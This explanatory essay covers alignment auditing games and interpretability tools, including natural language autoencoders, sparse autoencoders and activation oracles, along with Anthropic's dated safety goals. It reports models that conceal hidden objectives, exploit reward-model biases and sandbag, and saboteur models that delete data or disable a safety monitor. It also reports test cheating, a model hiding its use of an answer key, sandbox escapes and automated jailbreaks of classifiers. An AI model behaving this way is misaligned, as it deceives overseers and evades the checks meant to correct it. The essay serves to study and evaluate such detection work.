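Nanda's team wanted tasks that researchers could fail. The hardest goal is to find a flaw that nobody has described and that the model conceals. Setting a task for this is difficult because nobody has a list of the flaws in an ordinary model. Auditing games solve this problem by having one team plant a hidden flaw in a model, which other teams try to find without knowing what it is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can check their answers.

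### A model that exploits its graders

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of exploiting mistakes in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training in place of human judges. A chat model that learned what these mistakes were could earn high scores for bad answers.

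*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model's training. The model first learned from texts that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and some were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it talked to users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

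An auditor who noticed chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong had found only a symptom. To win, the auditor had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting the reward models' biases, which was the common cause of such symptoms.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams succeeded. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. The result was encouraging, but it did not show which of the two that team had needed.

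### Looking inside, or looking it up

Later experiments suggest that the training data mattered a lot. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that both the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning.

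However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on texts that left out the invented documents. So the autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

Plain search also did well without it. In the 2026 experiments, some agents could search only the texts from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the flaw came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

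The 2025 game is therefore good evidence that blind auditors can uncover a model's hidden objective, but weaker evidence that they need to look inside the model to do it.

### From four teams to 56 models

Anthropic replaced the human auditors with AI agents because people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to run it many times. Researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, so they can compare how often it wins with and without a given tool.

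On its own, the 2025 agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic's short announcement thread gave only the 42% figure, although the introduction to the research gave both. The researchers warned that the results might be unrepresentative because they had used this game while developing the agent.

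A single flawed model is a narrow test of an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues widened the test by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, so there were 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

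The auditor was a small Claude model that could chat with the target and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and won if any was right. With chat alone, it won 35.5% of the time.

The three most successful tools did not examine the target's activations. The best raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write the openings of many texts, without the usual conversation format, and showed the auditor how the target continued them. A model trained to keep a secret in conversation may reveal it when completing a document.

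Tools that read or changed activations raised the auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training, the same tools made the auditor slightly worse on average.

Sparse autoencoders did have one clear success, on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. An auditor using only chat found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts, while an auditor with an autoencoder found it in 8. But with either of two helper-model tools, the auditor found it in 15. An earlier comparison without the helper-model tools would have made the autoencoder look much more important.

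Some of the failures were the auditor's fault. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool supplies relevant evidence without helping the person or agent who uses it.

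A tool can also produce false evidence. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the auditor's success to 22.3%, because the models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which might narrow this gap because they represent an activation as a short text in ordinary English instead of a set of latents that somebody has to interpret.

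It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives a list of activations, h, and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to produce the original list. If its attempt is ĥ, training tries to minimise the reconstruction error, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

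score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always output h̄ regardless of the text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

A verbaliser can score highly even when its text is false or unreadable. The researchers therefore started by training the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model. In early experiments without this step, some verbalisers' text became garbled while their scores kept rising.

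They also checked whether the two models were passing information in a hidden code. Rewording a text should destroy such a code and ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so there was little sign of a hidden code.

False statements were a bigger problem. Given two lines of verse about a rabbit, the tool described a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Such mistakes were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. They could check this only for claims about the input text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's private reasoning is correct.

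*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective tests the wrong thing, because a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Similarly, a guest told to look for the doctor by the window may find the right person even if that person is a dentist.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for individual claims. A good score for a whole text does not show that every sentence in it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tried deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to reliably test any single claim.

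Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder's texts can lose useful information even as its reconstruction improves. They trained autoencoders on a small open model and repeatedly tested what the texts revealed. One test checked whether the texts revealed when a passage's author had lived, which the model could seldom state correctly when asked but which its activations partly encoded. Another checked whether they revealed which mathematical technique the model was using when it had to answer a problem immediately. Scores on all the tests rose quickly during the first 100 training steps, but scores on these two later fell while reconstruction was still improving.

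Sparse autoencoders had the same weakness in 2024. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, after long training, facts useful to an auditor may give way to facts more useful for rebuilding the numbers.

### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that exploits its graders, and made the game harder. In the hardest condition, the auditor could not search any training data. The researchers also trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents.

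Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the answer, and found text describing the addition as a known bias of reward models.

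This is a large improvement on the other tools, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Comparing this range with the 13% from July 2025 is misleading because the later study used a different auditor and set-up.

The choice of where to read the activations may make the new tool look better than it would in a real audit. The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When autoencoders were trained on a later layer, their output mentioned some of the odd behaviours but never the reward models behind them. The sparse autoencoder used the same layer as the new tool, so the comparison between them was fair, but somebody auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

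The researchers' other choice was to change the grading rubric. An AI model judged the auditors' reports using a rubric from the 2025 study, which the researchers thought gave too little credit for evidence from the audited model's internals, so they added a clause to count it. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the AI agreed with them, then kept it unchanged for all the runs. They disclosed the change, and it is reasonable because the old rubric was written with training data in mind, but it meant that the people who built the tool also decided what counted as success for it.

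Removing the training data also changed the standard. In 2025, an auditor could win by finding the training documents that revealed the model's flaw. In 2026, Anthropic wanted to know whether an auditor could win without them. It reasonably argued that the data responsible for a flaw in a real model might be extremely rare, or that there might be no particular data to find. The new rule also made Anthropic's own older tool, sparse autoencoders, look worse. They had seemed valuable in 2025 but hardly helped in 2026.

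However, the rule excluded the new tool's strongest competitor, a search of the texts from the first training stage. When auditors could search those texts, search alone did well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. A company that audits its own model normally has those texts. The 12% to 15% result therefore supports the claim that the tool can uncover a model's motive, but it doesn't show that a developer would need the tool to find this one.

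This tightening was fair because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the change and reported results with and without the data. They also found that the tool helped auditors who could search all the training data. Saying now that the 2025 teams hadn't really succeeded would be moving the goalposts, since the rules allowed them to use the data.

### Flaws that nobody planted

In all these games, researchers deliberately introduced the models' flaws, which may make the flaws easier to detect from the models' internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that brief training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A flaw that develops gradually throughout training could be more diffuse.

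Results on planted flaws can look impressive. In a game called Taboo, researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested a tool of the same name, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The paper reports that the tool identified the secret word with 21% accuracy, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

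*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes another tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, on average over many texts. When the researchers applied it to a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, it produced "reward" and "bias". For a model disposed to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick".

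The lens also picked up representations that nobody had planted, producing "fake" and "fictional" during some alignment tests. When the researchers removed those representations, harmful tendencies that the model had otherwise concealed could emerge. These words are good clues for somebody who already suspects the answer, but the tool-to-agent gap suggests that they would help others less.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on behaviour that arose naturally. They collected a model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompts to find what caused it.

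For example, Google's model Gemma misread a short function that generates random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of possible values as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts. The original names had apparently led the model to misinterpret the arithmetic.

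The researchers then showed other AI models the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after an AI agent spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool.

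All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted flaws, so this negative result is important. But Karvonen and colleagues had changed the task as well as the source of the flaws. In an auditing game, the auditor has to discover something hidden in the model, whereas the predictor here could see the behaviour and had to judge what would have happened with a different prompt.

The tools may be bad at the second task. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the texts from the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tested whether such texts could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training and a better design didn't help, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what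 a model would have done in other circumstances.

Natural language autoencoders have helped researchers find the cause of at least one flaw that nobody had planted deliberately. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's texts referred to the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not really an English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English with answers left in the original languages. The discovery is good independent evidence that the texts were right. However, the researchers already knew about the behaviour and did not test whether an auditor without the tool would have found the cause as quickly.

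### False alarms and concealment

Requiring auditors to name a flawed model's exact motive prevents them from winning by suspecting everything. But if they investigate only flawed models, the game can't measure how often they would wrongly flag a clean one.

The rate of false alarms matters most when real flaws are rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and an audit catches 90% of those but flags 10% of the clean ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 clean ones, so a flagged model will probably be clean.

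The UK government's AI Security Institute included clean models in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some of their tests. The other three were clean, but could have odd, harmless habits meant to make them look suspicious.

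The auditors had 160 person-hours to talk to the models, read their answers and train probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three clean models of sandbagging. In a further 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

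The probes did better than methods that only examined what the models wrote. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the harmless habits, so the auditors struggled to know when to trust them. Training worked best, and a single correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved a clean model too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Developers may therefore find sandbagging easier to remove than to detect.

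Taylor and colleagues caution that the opposing team trained the flaw directly into the models, which may have made it harder to find than one that arose by accident. The study also had only one team of auditors.

Anthropic's auditors did much better in a game with three saboteurs and two clean models. The saboteurs had learned to damage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor they were meant to repair. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The researcher was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each clean model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

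This success came from reading transcripts of the models' behaviour, not from interpretability, and it depended on a human researcher. The automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations, but its summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the system lost it when combining thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations one by one.

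Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteur models to hide what they were doing, and one model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The team proposes testing next on models that conceal their aims or that behave well whenever they recognise a test.

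## Anthropic's dated public goals for interpretability

Anthropic has also set public goals, with deadlines, for its interpretability work as a whole. These are harder to grade than the auditing games, in which auditors either name the planted flaw or don't.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei wrote that the company had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. The 2027 deadline applies to the first goal, not to the MRI.

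Amodei was optimistic partly because of new work on circuits, which are groups of features that show the steps between a question and its answer. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". He was also encouraged by the 2025 auditing game, in which some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. But he conceded that even a complete list of concepts and circuits would leave a gap between theory and practical value.

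The 2027 date seems to be based on roughly when Amodei thought people would need interpretability tools, rather than on the 5–10 years he thought the tools would take to mature. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked.

### Words without a test

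Amodei did not specify a test for the 2027 goal, and several of its words are ambiguous. "Reliably" might refer to how many flaws the tools catch, how rarely they report flaws in a sound model, or both.

Judging whether tools detect "most" of a model's problems requires a total, and nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has. Suppose a developer knows of six flaws, and its tools detect those six but no others. If the model has four more flaws that nobody has noticed, the tools have detected 60% of the total. If it has fourteen more, they have detected only 30%. The developer can't tell which case is true.

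It's also unclear what counts as a problem. Amodei hoped eventually to have a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. If the tools did well on jailbreaks and badly on lying, the verdict would depend on whether someone counted kinds of problem or individual cases, and on how much extra weight they gave the dangerous ones.

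Even the date is ambiguous. Strictly, "by 2027" means before 1 January 2027, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026. But many people would accept a result at any time during 2027.

Amodei recognised a version of this difficulty when he argued against laws requiring companies to scan their models. He thought the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what such a law should require. A company that sets itself the goal of scanning its models also has trouble saying when it has met that goal.

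It can still be clear that a vague goal has not been met. In the hardest version of Anthropic's auditing game, auditors with its best new tool still failed most of the time, which is clearly not reliable detection. The vagueness would matter more if the tools caught, say, half of the planted flaws. Anthropic could then declare success and its critics failure, without either contradicting the sentence from 2025.

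### A goal due on 1 October 2026

Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, for example those at AI Safety Level 4. Level 4 was a tier in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI note that the new version drops the Level 4 standards, which Anthropic had never clearly defined.

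The new policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic accepted that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, but it sets the goals and judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund describe as "grading its own homework". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic did promise to report whether it had achieved each goal, and to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't carry them out.

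Anthropic named one goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document describing the principles it wants its models to follow. The full wording is in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed. The target date was 1 October 2026, and Anthropic published its self-assessment on 19 October.

| What the goal required | Confidence stated beforehand | Self-assessment |
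|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution in step with the one used in training | Moderate | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | Moderate | Ran the check, found nothing that existing reviews were missing, and stopped running it routinely |
| Use both interpretability and other techniques to assess models' alignment | High for the other techniques, moderate for interpretability | Interpretability is an important part of the method, and evidence from it features in all recent system cards |
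| Aim for interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | Moderate | No direct answer |
| Thoroughly red-team (attack, in order to test) the arguments that the models are aligned | High, if this counts as a part that doesn't involve interpretability | Done with deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended |

Only the fourth row bears on progress in interpretability. In February, Anthropic hoped that the tools would reveal something that behavioural tests miss. In October, it reported that it uses the tools and includes their results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about how it tested each model. Using the tools and publishing their results does not show that they revealed anything the behavioural tests missed.

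The original wording left Anthropic some discretion. Anthropic wrote that it "will ensure" its assessments use interpretability, but only that it "will aim" for the extra signal, and it did not define "meaningful". On 10 July, the company revised the goal to specify that its 90-day period for updating the public Constitution starts when it deploys a model trained on the new text. It did not change the sentence about interpretability.

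The admitted shortfall in red-teaming is a little surprising, because Anthropic had been more confident about the parts of the assessment that did not involve interpretability. It had warned in February that its existing exercises were too limited to be thorough. In October it did not explain why it had done less than intended.

Anthropic then retired the goal "in its current form" while it reflects on which goals are most effective for alignment. This reason is weak because readers can't tell from it whether the goal was too hard, too vague or simply the wrong one, so they can't judge whether the company kept its promise not to weaken goals. Anthropic had a much better reason for dropping the check on training data, since it had run the check on two samples and found nothing in either.

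This falls just short of a moved goalpost. Anthropic answered an easier question than the one it had asked in February, and it didn't point out the difference. But it marked the goal "Retired" rather than "Completed", its label for goals it has met, so it did not use the easier question to claim success. Retiring the goal leaves alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal (the others are security, safeguards and policy). On the same page, Anthropic still expects to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks is plausible as soon as early 2027.

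### What interpretability added to the system cards

Anthropic may have met the original clause without saying so. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes several uses of interpretability in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, some of which revealed things that the model's behaviour alone would not have.

In one test, the model came across an answer key while exploring the computer it was working on. Anthropic's researchers used an activation verbaliser to put the model's activations into words. According to that text, the model had decided to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". The model did answer this way, and someone who read only the answer might have thought its low confidence was appropriate.

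This is close to the goal in the clause, but a verbaliser's text can be false, and a model can express low confidence for innocent reasons. The finding also goes beyond what behavioural methods could show only if the model's written reasoning didn't reveal the same thing.

The second example is stronger because the researchers intervened. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions, and when it did, sparse autoencoder features for security risks and unsafe code were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using them to recognise that an action was risky and should be avoided. No test of behaviour would have shown this, and an alarm attached to those features might have gone off when the model was being careful. But the researchers already knew about the hacking, so the tools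 helped to explain a known problem rather than detect a new one.

The third example concerns models that recognise tests, the weakness Anthropic had exposed by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe indicated that Mythos recognised a test between 8% and 17% of the time. Suppressing this awareness made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the awareness or all of it, so the result can't be used to correct the original scores. Anthropic addressed the problem more decisively by writing less obvious tests, which is an improvement in behavioural testing.

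Interpretability added some signal, and on a lenient reading a single good example satisfies the clause. To judge how much it added, readers would need to know what Anthropic would have concluded about each model without it. Anthropic has made similar comparisons in its auditing game studies, which test auditors with and without a given tool.

The largest change in Anthropic's overall judgement during this period came instead from incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents.

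The next models show why a signal beyond behaviour would be valuable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The test results therefore don't establish whether the model has become safer or just better at noticing tests.

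### Twenty-four comparisons with human attackers

Another goal from the same roadmap was much easier to grade. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, and it runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find ways around them. In February 2026, it set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal too, because progress on a research problem might be hard to predict.

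Anthropic built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from its bounties, each against three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants had weeks or months. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early.

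The three classifiers were tested on the same eight questions, so the 24 results aren't independent. Even counting only the eight questions, if the two competitors were equally good, the system would win all eight about once in 256 tries (2⁸), so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

The result doesn't fully match the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only biological-weapons classifiers. The goal also referred to the participants' *collective* abilities, and hundreds of people might find a greater variety of jailbreaks than one system, even if the system has the best single entry on every question. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it had set. It has promised to publish the details but has not yet done so.

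Anthropic also graded this goal itself, so self-grading can't explain why one verdict is so much clearer than the other. Here the company had named a rival beforehand, and it reported a score that could have gone the other way. Outsiders now know exactly which data to ask for, whereas they would have much less idea what to request to check whether interpretability had provided a "meaningful signal".

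In Anthropic's defence, jailbreaks are easier to score than interpretability, since each one either gets past the classifier or doesn't. But the interpretability goal included testing the assessments on deliberately misaligned models, which partly solves this problem. Anthropic could have run the assessments with and without interpretability and counted the flaws each version found. Anthropic says it did less of this red-teaming with misaligned models than it had intended.

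Amodei has acknowledged the wider problem of companies reporting on themselves. In his September 2026 essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he wrote of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He was arguing for embedded outside evaluators with deeper access to a company's models and internal information. In October, Anthropic added to its roadmap a policy proposal on such evaluators, due on 15 December 2026.

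### The team changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had long worked mainly towards fully understanding neural networks. It had moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*.

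Lindsey's first reason is that safety work needs interpretability now. Anthropic wants to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect future models.

Another reason is that models may be getting harder to monitor from the outside. Developers often check for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations might detect thinking that the model doesn't write down.

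Lindsey also cites recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic has to find out why and explain it to the public. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time or what in its situation influenced it, which are natural questions for interpretability.

The argument about monitoring is persuasive, but it makes the October decision look worse. If a model's output is becoming less informative, what interpretability adds to behavioural methods matters more now than in February. Anthropic had retired its only dated roadmap goal on that subject six weeks earlier.

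None of Lindsey's reasons concerns how well the old programme was going, whereas disappointing progress was one of DeepMind's. Lindsey's reasons would apply whether or not full understanding was getting closer, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether it was.

The change of priorities isn't a moved goalpost under the strict definition, because Lindsey announced it and gave reasons, and the old programme had no deadline. But he announced it only after the priorities had shifted, and much of the shift happened while the roadmap goal was still in force.

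Outside researchers have had only days to respond. Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's change because research chosen for its foreseeable uses may miss the most important discoveries. His objection applies here too, and is somewhat stronger now that a second leading team has moved away from the goal of full understanding. Lindsey's team will, however, continue some basic science on how models think and generalise from their training.

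The change affects Amodei's two predictions differently. He had said the MRI would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, and Anthropic's team now spends less time on that aim. The 2027 goal was only to detect problems, so the new work on monitoring is, if anything, closer to it than the old programme was. But results that take 6 to 18 months from the announcement will arrive between June 2027 and June 2028. That is too late if "by 2027" means by the start of the year, and some of them will be too late even if it means by the end.

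## The 2026 claim that single neurons were readable all along

While the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were moving away from the goal of full understanding, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire concluded that it may be much closer than he had feared. His long essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026 as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, the field spent years building tools to untangle neurons that were mostly readable already.

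Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-authored an influential 2020 paper on the neurons of image models, and three years later he started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. This case is easier to judge than most because the same person set both the old standard and the new one.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

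The 2020 paper's textbook example of a polysemantic neuron was one in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under the superposition explanation, this mixture is arbitrary, so knowing that a neuron responds to cats tells you almost nothing about what else it responds to.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

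The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody who believed in a cat-and-car neuron would have expected it. Without such checks, a clever person can find a theme in almost any list. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, unintentionally illustrated this in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* by inventing a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things. The hidden theme is that they all come from Italy. To test whether such a neuron detects Italian products, a researcher would have to try other Italian products and similar products from elsewhere.

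Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization". A neuron begins by detecting one pattern, and during training it comes to detect related patterns, and can then extend to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model started with the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would think it was an arbitrary mixture. In another model he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses written in base64. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

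He blames only part of the difficulty on misreading. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and he attributes this partly to weak tools and partly to the network's design, which made its later layers overflow. He reports that after later design improvements, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is good evidence that ordinary design choices affect how readable a network is. It also means that some neurons in the original network were not readable all along, and researchers had to change the network to get readable ones.

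### Poles, and the audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's best-known number counts "poles" rather than neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. One works as a gate and is close to zero when shut. The other can be positive or negative. If the gate is at 2, the activation is 6 when the other number is 3 and −6 when it is −3. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. The neuron's positive side is one pole and its negative side is the other.

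In a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates depend on a person or an AI model judging whether a pole's extra uses are related in meaning to its main one.

Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles pass, between 80% and 90% of neurons have two passing poles, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. Even a neuron with two passing poles could have two unrelated functions, one for each pole.

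### From 1.7% to 90%

Commentators soon compared the 90% with a figure from Cammarata's time at OpenAI, where the 2023 project interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Others objected that the two numbers are not comparable. Cammarata had also re-examined GPT-2 XL, and that result helps show what changed.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
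| What was counted | 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Poles |
| Who wrote the labels | GPT-4 | Cammarata, working with modern AI tools | Cammarata, working with modern AI tools |
| What counted as success | The label predicts the neuron's activity well | One main meaning | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 2023 project used the older kind of automated interpretability score. GPT-4 described each neuron, then used the description to guess how strongly each word would activate it. A score of 1 meant the guesses followed the real activity perfectly. The 1.7% are the neurons that scored above 0.7, the score at which the description accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activity (0.7² = 0.49).

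The increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better labels, a more lenient definition, or both, because the model is the same and the sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points in each direction. A researcher could separate the two effects by scoring the new labels under the 2023 rule.

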